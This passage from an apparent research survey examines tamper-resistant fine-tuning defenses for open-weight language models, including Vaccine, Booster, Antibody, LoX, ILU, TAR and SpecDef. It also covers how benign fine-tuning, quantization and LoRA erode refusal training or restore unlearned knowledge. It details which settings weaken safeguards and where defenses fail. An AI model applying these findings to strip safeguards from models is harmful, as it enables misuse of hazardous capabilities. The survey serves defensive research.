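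A model with one hidden number $e$ shows how the two are connected. Let its output be $y = s\,e$, where $s$ is the sensitivity, and let the loss be half the squared distance from a target $t$. A step of gradient descent on $e$ changes the output by

$$\Delta y = -\eta\, s^2\,(y - t)$$

Halving $s$ halves the effect of any drift, as the defender wants. But under plain gradient descent it also cuts the clinic's progress per step to a quarter, because the gradient is half as large and each movement of $e$ has half the effect. These studies use the AdamW optimizer, which rescales gradients, so progress would fall to closer to half. The clinic avoids this slowdown only if the model becomes insensitive on harmful prompts but stays sensitive on discharge notes. Vaccine uses only harmful prompts during safety training, which may help, but nothing in its objective preserves sensitivity on other prompts.

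Huang and colleagues varied $\rho$ on SST2, with 1,000 examples and 10% harmful data, and the results show the price rising.

| $\rho$ | Harmful score | SST2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 |

Raising $\rho$ from 1 to 5 lowered the harmful score by 8.2 points and accuracy by 1.6. Raising it further to 10 lowered the harmful score by only another 2.0 points and accuracy by another 3.8. TAR showed a similar pattern when its developers raised the weight on tamper resistance.

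Training more layers at each update in T-Vaccine had much the same effect. Increasing the number from eight to 17 lowered the harmful score only from 15.0% to 14.2%, while accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.2%. Liu and colleagues also varied $\rho$, but five of the six accuracy figures are identical to those in their table for an unrelated setting, and the default model's accuracy differs from the value they report elsewhere. The accuracy row may be a copying error, so it is poor evidence of how $\rho$ affects accuracy.

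Booster's penalty is narrower because it measures sensitivity only on harmful answers. Its effect on benign fine-tuning depends on how far harmful and benign gradients overlap. In Booster's ablation, raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 20 reduced the harmful score from 25.6% to 5.2%, while SST2 accuracy stayed at about 93.4%. Booster may be selective, or SST2 may be too easy to reveal a loss in accuracy. The same sweep on GSM8K would help distinguish these explanations.

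Booster can also lose the safeguard itself. At a $\lambda$ of 100, the harmful score jumped to 77.2%, probably because the penalty overwhelmed the training on refusals. With a simulated step length $\alpha$ of 0.01, the harmful score was 4.7%, but much longer steps gave scores above 70%. A developer who turns up the strength may therefore make the model less safe, and SST2 accuracy would not reveal the problem.

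### The part of Antibody that an open release would keep

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, March 2026) combines training before release with control over the fine-tuning itself. Before release, it trains the weights toward a flat region of the harmful loss, where no small change lowers that loss much. It estimates flatness with one simulated step, so, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, this part amounts to Booster with a $\lambda$ that adapts at every update. An additional term trains the model to keep refusing after the simulated step.

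During fine-tuning, the provider's software compares how likely the model is to give the customer's answer $y$ with how likely it is to refuse:

$$r = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(\text{refusal} \mid x)}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\pi$ the probability the model assigns. Each example in a batch then gets a weight proportional to $e^{r}$. If a batch held only two examples, with scores of 2 and −2, their weights would be 0.98 and 0.02, and the second would hardly affect the update.

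Nguyen and colleagues added these components one at a time. They used Llama 2 7B and 1,000 GSM8K examples, 20% of them harmful.

| Components | Harmful score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alignment | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| Flat-loss training | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Flat-loss training and weighted fine-tuning | 4.4 | 13.8 |
| All components | 1.2 | 15.1 |

An open release would keep the flat-loss training and the refusal term but lose the weighting, which runs on whatever machine does the fine-tuning. The table doesn't include that combination, and the nearest evidence is from adding the refusal term to Booster without weighted fine-tuning. In the same setting, this lowered the harmful score from 9.1% to 5.3% and accuracy from 16.3% to 15.3%. With 2,500 examples the term no longer helped, and the harmful score was 48.5% with it and 44.5% without it. Losing the weighting would therefore probably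 raise the 1.2% harmful score to about 5% to 13% on 1,000 examples, and far more on a larger set.

Removing the weighting would harm accuracy less than safety, since the weighting had lowered accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%. But flat-loss training, the part that an open release keeps, shows no clear advantage over Booster. Its harmful score is 13.0%, worse than Booster's 9.1%. According to another of the paper's ablations, the adaptive $\lambda$ consistently lowers Booster's harmful score, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures.

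The clinic could run the weighted fine-tuning itself. It took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26 on one large graphics card, and could protect against a few bad examples included in the data by accident. But like the null-space gate, it could discount the clinic's overdose records if the model tends to refuse questions about overdoses.

The developer also loses control of the learning rate at release. Even with weighted fine-tuning, Antibody's harmful score began to rise significantly at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which is common for LoRA, and Booster's began to rise at a lower one.

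Nguyen and colleagues also retested the older defenses, after noting that earlier studies had drawn their safety training, attack and test prompts from overlapping sets. With separate sets and 20% harmful data on SST2, Vaccine's harmful score was 44.2%, worse than the 36.3% for ordinary alignment. Booster still lowered the score, to 14.3%, and kept accuracy at 92.6%, almost the same as the baseline's 92.7%. Booster's result therefore looks more solid than Vaccine's in the service setting, though later retests of Booster and T-Vaccine include attacks with full access to the weights.

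### Combining Vaccine and Booster

Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a study from September 2026, merge Vaccine and Booster into one method, VaccineBooster. Each update adds Booster's correction to the gradient that Vaccine computes from shifted hidden states:

$$g = g_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\left(g_h - \tilde g_h\right)$$

Here $g_{\text{safe}}$ is Vaccine's gradient, and $g_h$ and $\tilde g_h$ are the harmful gradients before and after a simulated harmful step. The defense is applied entirely before release, so an open-weight model would keep all of it. The attack is also closer to what an open-weight developer should expect, since it trains Llama 2 7B on 500 harmful examples and no other data.

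The study doesn't measure accuracy on any downstream task or include a model with ordinary alignment for comparison. After the attack, VaccineBooster had the lowest score from an automatic moderation tool, at 0.315, against 0.411 for Vaccine alone and 0.401 for Booster alone. But it refused only 20% of harmful prompts, while Booster alone refused 50%. Akram and colleagues used ten prompts and ran each setting once. When they repeated the VaccineBooster run, the model refused 40%, and they present the trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals only as a pattern they observed.

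The Booster part may also have been too weak to have much effect. Its default $\lambda$ was 0.001, 5,000 times smaller than in the original method, where even 0.1 gave only modest protection. The model labeled as Booster alone may therefore have been close to an ordinary aligned model.

The earlier *Booster* study combined the two methods and did measure accuracy. With only 500 safety examples, adding Vaccine to Booster lowered the average harmful score from 45.1% to 41.2% and average accuracy from 94.1% to 93.4% across SST2 runs with 500 to 2,500 fine-tuning examples. Both changes are small, but SST2 is the task least likely to reveal a larger loss of accuracy.

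## How ordinary fine-tuning wears safeguards down

Safeguard erosion is the opposite problem to poor trainability. The clinic's fine-tuning succeeds, but the model now answers requests it used to refuse. Precautions that an attacker would skip are worth considering here, because the clinic never wanted to remove the safeguard.

### The first systematic demonstration

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune. They used three popular datasets with no harmful purpose, Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct. LLaVA-Instruct is used to train models to follow instructions about images, so they attached an image encoder to Llama before training on it. They trained for one pass over each dataset, using the officially recommended settings for Llama. They then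 gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst rating.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
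| Llama 2 7B Chat, Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0.0 | 18.8 |

Training on 100 openly harmful examples brought GPT-3.5 Turbo to 91.8%, so harmless data did much less damage than a deliberate attack. The damage was consistently worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, so a test covering only a few kinds of request could miss most of the change.

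### Why harmless training weakens refusal

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old skills as it learns new ones. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, since a dataset like Alpaca rewards the model for answering and hardly ever for declining.

*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) takes the first view, that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. It reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B became easier to misuse after fine-tuning on maths, film reviews or code, and it borrows remedies from continual learning, the study of how to train a network on new tasks without losing earlier ones. But a model that had forgotten how to refuse should need a lot of training to relearn it, and Guo and colleagues found that it needs little. They fine-tuned models on 100 harmless examples until many of their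 refusals had gone, then brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0% with 10 safety examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 were enough. Some of this recovery may be new learning, which they could have tested by giving the same 10 examples to a model with no safety training.

Guo and colleagues think that the refusal signal survives fine-tuning but is outweighed by a stronger signal for complying. They measured which words each layer of the model favored at the start of its answer to a harmful prompt. In the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up higher. They also copied the final layer's hidden state from the model before fine-tuning into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. This second result is weak evidence because almost nothing is computed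 after the final layer, so copying its output should restore nearly everything wherever the damage began.

A related explanation is that fine-tuning moves the model's hidden states away from refusal. Researchers can find a direction in those states that separates prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that this direction shifts most sharply in the first pass of training, when loss is high and updates are large, and only mildly later. To limit the shift, the paper adds a training penalty for changes in how far the hidden states lie along the original direction.

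*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest evidence that pressure to be helpful weakens safeguards. It found that a model trained to answer harmless prompts it would previously have refused can become less likely to refuse harmful ones, while ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that harmless examples do the most damage when they resemble harmful answers and differ from refusals.

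*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations. One is that safety training affects only the first few words of an answer. Another is "elasticity", a model's tendency to return to the behavior it learned from the much larger pretraining data. These explanations overlap a lot. A model that learns to answer everything will also move away from refusal, and if safety training changed only the opening words, a small shift is enough to undo it.

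### What newer models show

Newer models are not clearly safer to fine-tune, although the results depend heavily on how the user trains them. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct for five passes through the Alpaca dataset. They compared ordinary training of all the weights with LoRA and with ASAM, an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, 100 examples | Harmful answers, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
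|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all weights | 75.4 | 71.2 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, ASAM | 63.3 | 68.5 | 59.6 | 35.9 |
| Llama, LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, all weights | 63.6 | 57.9 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen, ASAM | 32.7 | 60.3 | 73.3 | 61.9 |
| Qwen, LoRA | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

Before fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the prompts and scored 68.6% on MMLU. Qwen's figures were 7.3% and 74.3%.

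When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights on 100 examples, which takes 25 steps, its MMLU score fell by 13.6 points, and after 5,000 examples it was close to chance. They describe the loss of general ability as limited compared with the loss of safety, which understates the loss for Llama. Their learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues took from Llama 2's official recipe. A clinic that got such a model would probably notice the damage and start again with gentler settings.

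The Llama model trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples is more worrying. It gave harmful answers to 44.8% of the prompts but lost only 3.3 points on MMLU, so an ordinary check would not reveal the problem. After the same training, Qwen gave harmful answers to 9.1%, so the choice of model matters as well as the method. The clinic would probably use LoRA too, on about 1,500 records.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found much less damage. The researchers trained four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets for five passes, using four combinations of LoRA settings. They tested each model on 1,840 harmful prompts. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes and then fell again. On the four tasks with checkable answers, both 8-billion-parameter models ended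 about as safe as they started, the 4-billion Qwen model ended safer, and only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, ended less safe on average.

The early rise fits the sharp early movement that *Anchoring Refusal Direction* describes. The later recovery is harder to explain by simple forgetting, because nothing in the training data would teach the model to refuse. The clinic also faces a trade-off, because a single pass could leave the model near its least safe point, while further passes make the model more likely to memorize patients' records.

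Such studies count some harmless replies as harmful. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models to answer with a single letter or with yes or no, some of the models began to answer harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, their judge model, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. A second judge, which looked only for refusals, led to different conclusions about the same models.

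*DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found more damage after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on seven specific tasks at two learning rates. Raising the rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $2 \times 10^{-4}$ improved accuracy on most tasks but made all three models lose much more of their safety. Mistral, which complied with 65.5% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning, got substantially worse even at the lower rate. An honest user who picks the setting with the best task accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that is bad for safety.

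### Removed knowledge can return

Fine-tuning can also bring back knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that this can happen after training on a small amount of harmless, loosely related text that doesn't contain the missing answers. In one test, they made a Llama 2 model unlearn the Harry Potter books. After they trained it on passages with every sentence naming Hermione Granger removed, it began to produce her name again. Recovery worked over 70% of the time after light unlearning and less often after heavier unlearning. They found the same effect with hazardous knowledge and conclude that current unlearning methods suppress a model's output without reliably removing the underlying knowledge.

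*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that whether fine-tuning brings back unlearned content depends more on the sentence structure of the new data than on its topic. Text structured like the forgotten content restored it even when the subject was different, because the two produced similar hidden states and gradients. If this is right, a hospital fine-tuning a model that has unlearned biosecurity cannot judge its risk only by how close its data are to that subject. The paper proposes that developers vary the wording of the material used for unlearning. This suppressed relearning, sped up unlearning and reduced the usual loss of general ability.

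### LoX and the cost of a stronger push

Low-rank extrapolation (LoX) tries to protect refusal by exaggerating the safety training a model has already had. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards. They find the few directions in which each weight matrix changed most, then push the weights further along them:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W + \alpha\, \text{Proj}_k(\Delta W)$$

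$\Delta W$ is the change that safety training made to the weights, and $\text{Proj}_k$ keeps only the part along its $k$ main directions. For Llama 2 7B, the researchers used $k = 6$ and $\alpha = 1.25$. If safety training moved the weights 1 unit along one of these directions, LoX extends the move to 2.25 units. If fine-tuning then moves the weights back by 1 unit, an ordinary model loses all its safety training along that direction, while the LoX model keeps 1.25 units, more than the ordinary model had at release.

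This calculation should not slow learning along other directions, and six directions are very few in a matrix with thousands. The table shows results after harmless fine-tuning, without and with LoX. Harmful answers are reported as the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that the model answered harmfully.

| Model and number of safety examples | Harmful answers after GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful answers after Alpaca |
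|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 22,500 | 47 → 13 | 35.4 → 34.4 | 69 → 56 |
| Llama 2, 65,600 | 11 → 0 | 37.1 → 36.5 | 32 → 9 |
| Mistral, 22,500 | 12 → 10 | 26.5 → 26.6 | 80 → 77 |
| Mistral, 65,600 | 22 → 10 | 28.8 → 27.7 | 69 → 66 |

The accuracy losses are about as large as chance alone could produce. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the better-trained Llama model gave harmful answers to 7% of prompts with LoX and 52% without, and its helpfulness rose slightly, from 2.07 to 2.23. But LoX hardly protected Mistral when it was fine-tuned on Alpaca. LoX depends on thorough prior safety training, and raising $\alpha$ can't make up for weak training. With the Mistral model trained on 65,600 safety examples, Perin and colleagues had to reduce $\alpha$ to 0.5 because larger values made the model produce nonsense.

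They also trained Llama for six passes at two learning rates per task, which gives a rough idea of how quickly the models learned. On GSM8K, the ordinary model reached its best accuracy, 34%, after three passes, and the LoX model reached its best, 33%, after two. On Dolly, the ordinary model's helpfulness score peaked at 3.03 after three passes, and the LoX model's peaked at 2.89 after five. LoX may therefore have slowed learning on open-ended instructions but not on maths. Neither result is conclusive, because the maths scores come from only 100 questions and the pass with the highest score is a crude measure of speed. At the highest learning rate on GSM8K, $10^{-4}$, the LoX model was no safer than the ordinary one after the first and sixth passes, and less safe after the second.

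### Making unlearning survive unrelated tasks

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, set out to make removed knowledge stay removed. Their method, ILU, adds a penalty to an existing unlearning loss $\mathcal{L}_u$:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}_u(\theta) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_w\, \mathcal{L}(w \circ \theta, D)\big|_{w=1} \right\rVert^2$$

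$D$ is a harmless dataset (GSM8K in most of the experiments), and $w$ is a single number that scales the model's output. The penalty is zero when slightly raising or lowering $w$ wouldn't reduce the model's loss on $D$. The aim is to make harmless training less likely to move the unlearned model back towards its old state. The penalty constrains only this one number. If it flattened the gradient for every weight, the model could hardly learn maths afterwards.

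The researchers removed biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr 7B and then fine-tuned it separately on each of six harmless tasks, including maths, film reviews and news stories. For forget accuracy during fine-tuning, the table gives the average over three points in each run. The last two columns are averages over the six tasks, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | Forget accuracy before fine-tuning | Forget accuracy during fine-tuning | Task accuracy |
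|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 63 | 82.5 |
| RMU | 32 | 58 | 82.4 |
| RMU with ILU | 32 | 35 | 82.3 |
| NPO | 48 | 53 | 80.3 |
| NPO with ILU | 44 | 44 | 81.2 |

All six tasks were unrelated to biosecurity, yet fine-tuning on them reversed most of RMU's unlearning. With ILU, the model did not regain the knowledge, even after fine-tuning on tasks that were not used in the penalty. Using three datasets in the penalty instead of one brought no improvement.

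ILU could have slowed learning and still produced equal task scores, because each run continued until accuracy stopped improving. Wang and colleagues also compared the models after every pass through the training data, and those with ILU were generally at least as accurate as the others. This is some of the better evidence that durability need not slow learning, although comparing models only after each pass can miss differences within the first one, and the tasks mostly have short answers.

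A second experiment, on Llama 3 8B Instruct, compared ILU with TAR. The two were equally durable, and the models learned the six tasks about equally well (85.8% with ILU and 86.2% with TAR). These tasks are a broader test than TAR's own, which used economics. ILU took about two hours to train and TAR about 124. The paper's results for the undefended model seem to contain an error. It lists that model's GSM8K accuracy as 0.75, while the other entries are percentages, and this lowers the model's average to 75.0%. If the true figure is 75%, the average becomes 87.4%, and the undefended model beats every unlearned one on maths by about 19 points. That gap isn't specific to ILU, since plain NPO scored much the same, but it would be a serious loss for a user who needed the model for calculations.

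ILU also protects better against ordinary fine-tuning than against deliberate attempts to restore the removed material. After one pass of fine-tuning on 60 examples of that material, forget accuracy rose to 64% with RMU alone, 46% with RMU and ILU, and 40% with RMU and sharpness-aware minimization.

### What the user can do

The simplest precaution is a lower learning rate. Qi and colleagues found that higher rates and smaller batches generally made Llama 2 less safe. But Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that with a lower rate, the clinic's model would be less accurate or need extra training steps to make up the difference. Choosing LoRA over full training requires nothing extra and did more for safety than ASAM in Guo and colleagues' tests, though the Llama results show that its protection can disappear as the amount of data grows.

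Mixing safety examples into the training data seems more effective. Perin and colleagues tested this as an alternative to LoX, with safety examples making up 2.5% of the data. The model gave no harmful answers after fine-tuning on GSM8K or Dolly, and 4% of its answers were harmful after Alpaca. For a cooperative user, this matched or beat LoX in all three cases. Performance fell slightly, from 37.1% to 36.3% for accuracy on GSM8K and from 2.07 to 1.94 for helpfulness on Dolly.

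The choice of examples matters, however. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of seriously harmful answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 left it at 22.1%, four times the original 5.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that randomly chosen safety examples sometimes did nothing and occasionally made a model worse. Their method, DataRx, picks the examples where the model's own answer is furthest from a proper refusal. When safety examples made up 1% of the data, Llama 3 8B complied with 13.7% of harmful prompts on average with DataRx and 59.2% with random selection. DataRx requires the user to run every candidate prompt through the model first.

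A clinic that skipped this step could repair the model afterwards with the 10 to 50 safety examples that worked for Guo and colleagues. In their tests, general benchmark scores mostly stayed steady, but in one case accuracy on yes-or-no reading questions fell by 10.6 points. Those benchmarks also don't measure whether the repaired model has started refusing harmless questions about overdoses.

The clinic should test the model again after fine-tuning, whatever other precautions it takes. Running a few hundred prompts that cover many kinds of harm takes little computation, but someone has to read a sample of the answers, because an automatic judge may mistake gibberish for a harmful answer. If the original safeguard was unlearning, a refusal test won't detect whether it has worn off, so the clinic also needs to ask questions about the removed subject. For a small hospital, staff time is probably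 the largest cost of these precautions.

The original developer can recommend these steps but can't make anyone take them. Qi and colleagues suggest that a license could require a fine-tuned model to pass safety checks before release, but acknowledge that such terms are hard to monitor and enforce. They add that it is unclear who, if anyone, would be liable if a user accidentally removed a safeguard and the model then caused harm.

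## Quantization, LoRA adapters and model merging

Many people who adapt open models do more than ordinary fine-tuning. The hospital in Aarau ran 4-bit models and trained them with a form of LoRA, and other users merge models that strangers have uploaded. A defense can interfere with these operations, so that the quantized or merged model produces nonsense. The operations can also weaken the defense, which leaves an honest user with a less safe model than the one they downloaded. Researchers have studied the quantization of unlearned models in some detail but have published very little about merging tamper-resistant models.

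### Rounding weights to a grid

A quantizer splits the weights into blocks and rounds every weight in a block to the nearest point on a grid. In the simplest version, with $N$ bits per weight,

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{N-1} - 1}$$

The largest weight in the block therefore sets the step $\Delta$ for all the others. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, which gives 15 levels from $-7\Delta$ to $7\Delta$. If the largest weight is 1, the step is about 0.14, and a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.29. If a defense raises the largest weight to 100 and leaves the rest unchanged, the step grows to about 14, and every weight below about 7 in magnitude becomes zero.

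Quantizing in small blocks normally limits this kind of damage, because one huge weight in a block of 64 spoils only the other 63. SpecDef enlarges some singular values and adds layers to cancel the effect. But each singular value multiplies a pattern that covers the entire matrix. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, raising one from 10 to 100,000 gives a typical weight a size of about 24, if the pattern is spread evenly. The original weights are mostly hundredths, so rounding to steps of about 3.5 erases them in every block. The added layers can't repair this, because they shrink only the enlarged directions, while rounding errors occur in all directions.

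Rosati and colleagues say little about quantizing SpecDef models, but what they say fits this calculation. They tried quantization as a way around the defense and didn't report the results because quantizing the model immediately destroyed numerical stability. They also argue that simple quantization can't capture the range of numbers SpecDef needs.

The researchers count this effect of quantization in SpecDef's favor because it rules out an easy attack. They did not publish a quantized model's scores on ordinary tasks, so the consequence for honest users has to be inferred, but rounding has the same effect whatever the user's purpose. A hospital that wanted a large SpecDef model would presumably have to run it at 16 bits, which takes four times the memory of a 4-bit version and would rule it out for most hospitals.

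A user might be able to keep most of the saving by leaving the treated matrices and the added layers at 16 bits and quantizing everything else. With five treated 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in an 8-billion-parameter model, this would add about 250 megabytes to 4 gigabytes. Nobody seems to have tested it, and standard quantization software would not skip the right layers automatically.

### When quantization restores removed knowledge

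Quantization can also undo a safeguard. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, made models unlearn either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, then rounded the models' weights. The table shows results on the books for one of their methods, which raises the model's loss on the novels and uses a penalty to keep its predictions on related fan-written articles close to the original model's. The scores measure overlap with the reference text, from 0 to 100.

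| Model | Copying the books | Answering questions on the books | Answering questions on the fan articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Original, 4-bit | 85.3 | 36.8 | 50.5 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 |
| Unlearned, 8-bit | 12.4 | 10.1 | 35.1 |
| Unlearned, 4-bit | 75.6 | 34.6 | 51.3 |

At 4 bits, the unlearned model behaved much like the 4-bit original on all three measures. Quantization also restored the useful knowledge that unlearning had damaged. Across the four methods that try to protect general ability, the models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget before quantization and 83% after.

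Zhang and colleagues appear to have calculated the 83% by comparing each 4-bit model with the 4-bit original, which has itself lost some knowledge. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise from 13% to 54% for the news articles. Those figures match the earlier paper's copying scores when measured against the full-precision original. Measured against the 4-bit original, the 54% would be 92%. The recovery is large by either measure.

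Zhang and colleagues attribute the recovery to how little unlearning changes the weights. Developers usually unlearn with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ or less, to avoid harming the model's other abilities, so the weights hardly move. Rounding keeps a change only if it moves the weight past the midpoint between two grid points. If grid points are 0.14 apart and each weight changes by 0.0001, about 0.07% of weights would cross a midpoint. *QUAIL* (2026) found that over 99.9% of weights landed on the same 4-bit grid point before and after standard unlearning. The 8-bit grid is about 18 times finer, so more of the changes survive. GPTQ and AWQ, two popular quantization methods that use sample text to reduce rounding error, did not prevent the recovery. On the news articles, the score for forgotten knowledge rose from 27.1 to between 49 and 51 with either of these methods or with simple rounding.

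Wang and colleagues argue instead that unlearning leaves the model in a narrow basin of the forgetting loss and that rounding moves it out. This could explain why forgetting fails, but it is harder to see why a random change to the weights would also improve the model's answers about the fan articles. Both changes would follow if rounding mostly erased the unlearning update. The two explanations are compatible, however, and a flatter basin might help under either.

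### The cost of unlearning that survives rounding

A developer has to change the weights more for unlearning to survive quantization, and larger changes tend to damage general ability. Zhang and colleagues tried this with SURE, which uses a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ but updates only the parts of the model with the largest gradients on the forgotten text. Applying SURE to the method in the table cut the 4-bit model's copying score from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score on the fan articles also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. Applying it to another unlearning method reduced the score on a set of trivia questions from 6.7 to zero.

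Wang and colleagues simulate rounding of the most sensitive weights during unlearning and update only the layers that matter most for forgetting. On the news articles, this balanced forgetting and retention better than SURE. The 4-bit model scored 33.0 on forgotten knowledge and 38.9 on knowledge it should keep, compared with 34.6 and 32.5 for SURE. Plain unlearning scored 50.9 and 45.8, so the new method still lost some useful knowledge. Its score on forgotten knowledge was also higher than the 27.1 it had at full precision. The figures for plain unlearning are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so the paper doesn't independently confirm the original finding.

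An independent test found much less recovery. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, ran the same kinds of unlearning on the same two benchmarks, and memory of the forgotten text mostly fell after 4-bit quantization. In one test using the books, the copying score fell from 54.6 to 41.2. That score should have risen if quantization had undone the unlearning, though they describe their results as consistent with the rounding explanation. Many of their models had forgotten little, which left little to recover, but this can't be the whole reason because two models with copying scores of zero stayed at zero after quantization.

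One proposal is to unlearn with LoRA, which allows higher learning rates, and to add the result to the weights before quantizing. This most clearly helped general ability. In the best case, the 4-bit model scored 58.1 on material it should keep, compared with 50.2 after ordinary unlearning.

Most of these experiments concern books and news, whereas tamper-resistance research is mainly about hazardous knowledge, for which the evidence is more reassuring. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that 4-bit quantization raised one model's score on unlearned copyrighted text from 2.1 to 30.3, but that removal of hazardous knowledge was much more stable. *RepSelect* (2026), which removed biosecurity knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, reports that quantization raised the probability of correct answers by at most 0.1 points.

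The unlearning method probably matters too. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) presents a method that redirects a model's hidden states, and reports that 4-bit quantization barely affected forgetting in Llama 2 7B, did not affect it in Gemma 7B, and increased it in Qwen2 7B. RMU also works on hidden states, but Zhang and colleagues found that it did poorly on the books after quantization. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantization raised the score on knowledge the model was meant to forget by 9.4 points on the news articles, to 28.8, but lowered it by 5.4 points on the books.

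A clinic that quantizes an unlearned model to fit its graphics cards will therefore probably keep the safeguard against hazardous knowledge. The developer could check this before release by testing the 4-bit version, which takes far less computation than training the defense. There seem to be no published quantization results for TAR, SEAM or CTRAP. TAR's training uses a low learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, so its changes to the weights may be small enough for rounding to remove some of them.

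### Why LoRA can behave differently on a defended model

LoRA replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + s\,BA$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $s$ is a fixed scale. Only $B$ and $A$ change during training. $B$ normally starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original. If $G$ is the gradient that full fine-tuning would use for $W$, the first step of gradient descent on the adapter changes the matrix by

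$$\Delta W = -\eta\, s^2\, G A^\top A$$

LoRA's weight change can use only the $r$ directions in $A$. When $A$ is random, with a rank of 16 in a matrix 4,096 wide, those directions contain on average 16/4,096 of the gradient's squared length, or 0.4%. Training then updates $A$ as well, and users compensate for the restriction with higher learning rates, often around $10^{-4}$. But LoRA reaches different weights from full fine-tuning, and a defense trained only against full fine-tuning may never have been tested at those weights.

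Fine-tuning with LoRA could weaken a safeguard or make permitted tasks harder to learn. TAR illustrates the first possibility. All its simulated attacks updated every weight, and Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that its robustness to LoRA varied.

The headline average of 35.2% accuracy is very weak evidence about resistance to LoRA attacks, because only two of the 26 biosecurity attacks used LoRA. Even if both had restored the undefended model's 70.5% accuracy, an average of 32.3% across the other 24 would have produced the same figure. The LoRA attacks also used learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $4 \times 10^{-5}$, which are low for LoRA.

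Tamirisa and colleagues expect that adding such attacks to the training would fix the problem, as it did for another kind of attack. But protecting a model against more kinds of fine-tuning might also leave honest users with fewer kinds that work well.

A model defended with PATCHER learned maths much less well with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, so a defense might obstruct permitted learning. SEAM, by contrast, is designed to degrade a model when it is trained on harmful data, but even openly harmful LoRA training barely triggered this effect. Honest LoRA users are therefore probably fairly safe from triggering it by accident, but attackers who use LoRA also avoid most of the degradation.

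The *CTRAP* comparison, which used LoRA throughout, provides the broadest evidence on permitted tasks. Accuracy was about normal except for lower maths scores with Vaccine, so LoRA users should be able to fine-tune several defended models on short tasks. SpecDef is the clear exception because it makes LoRA training diverge too at high multipliers.

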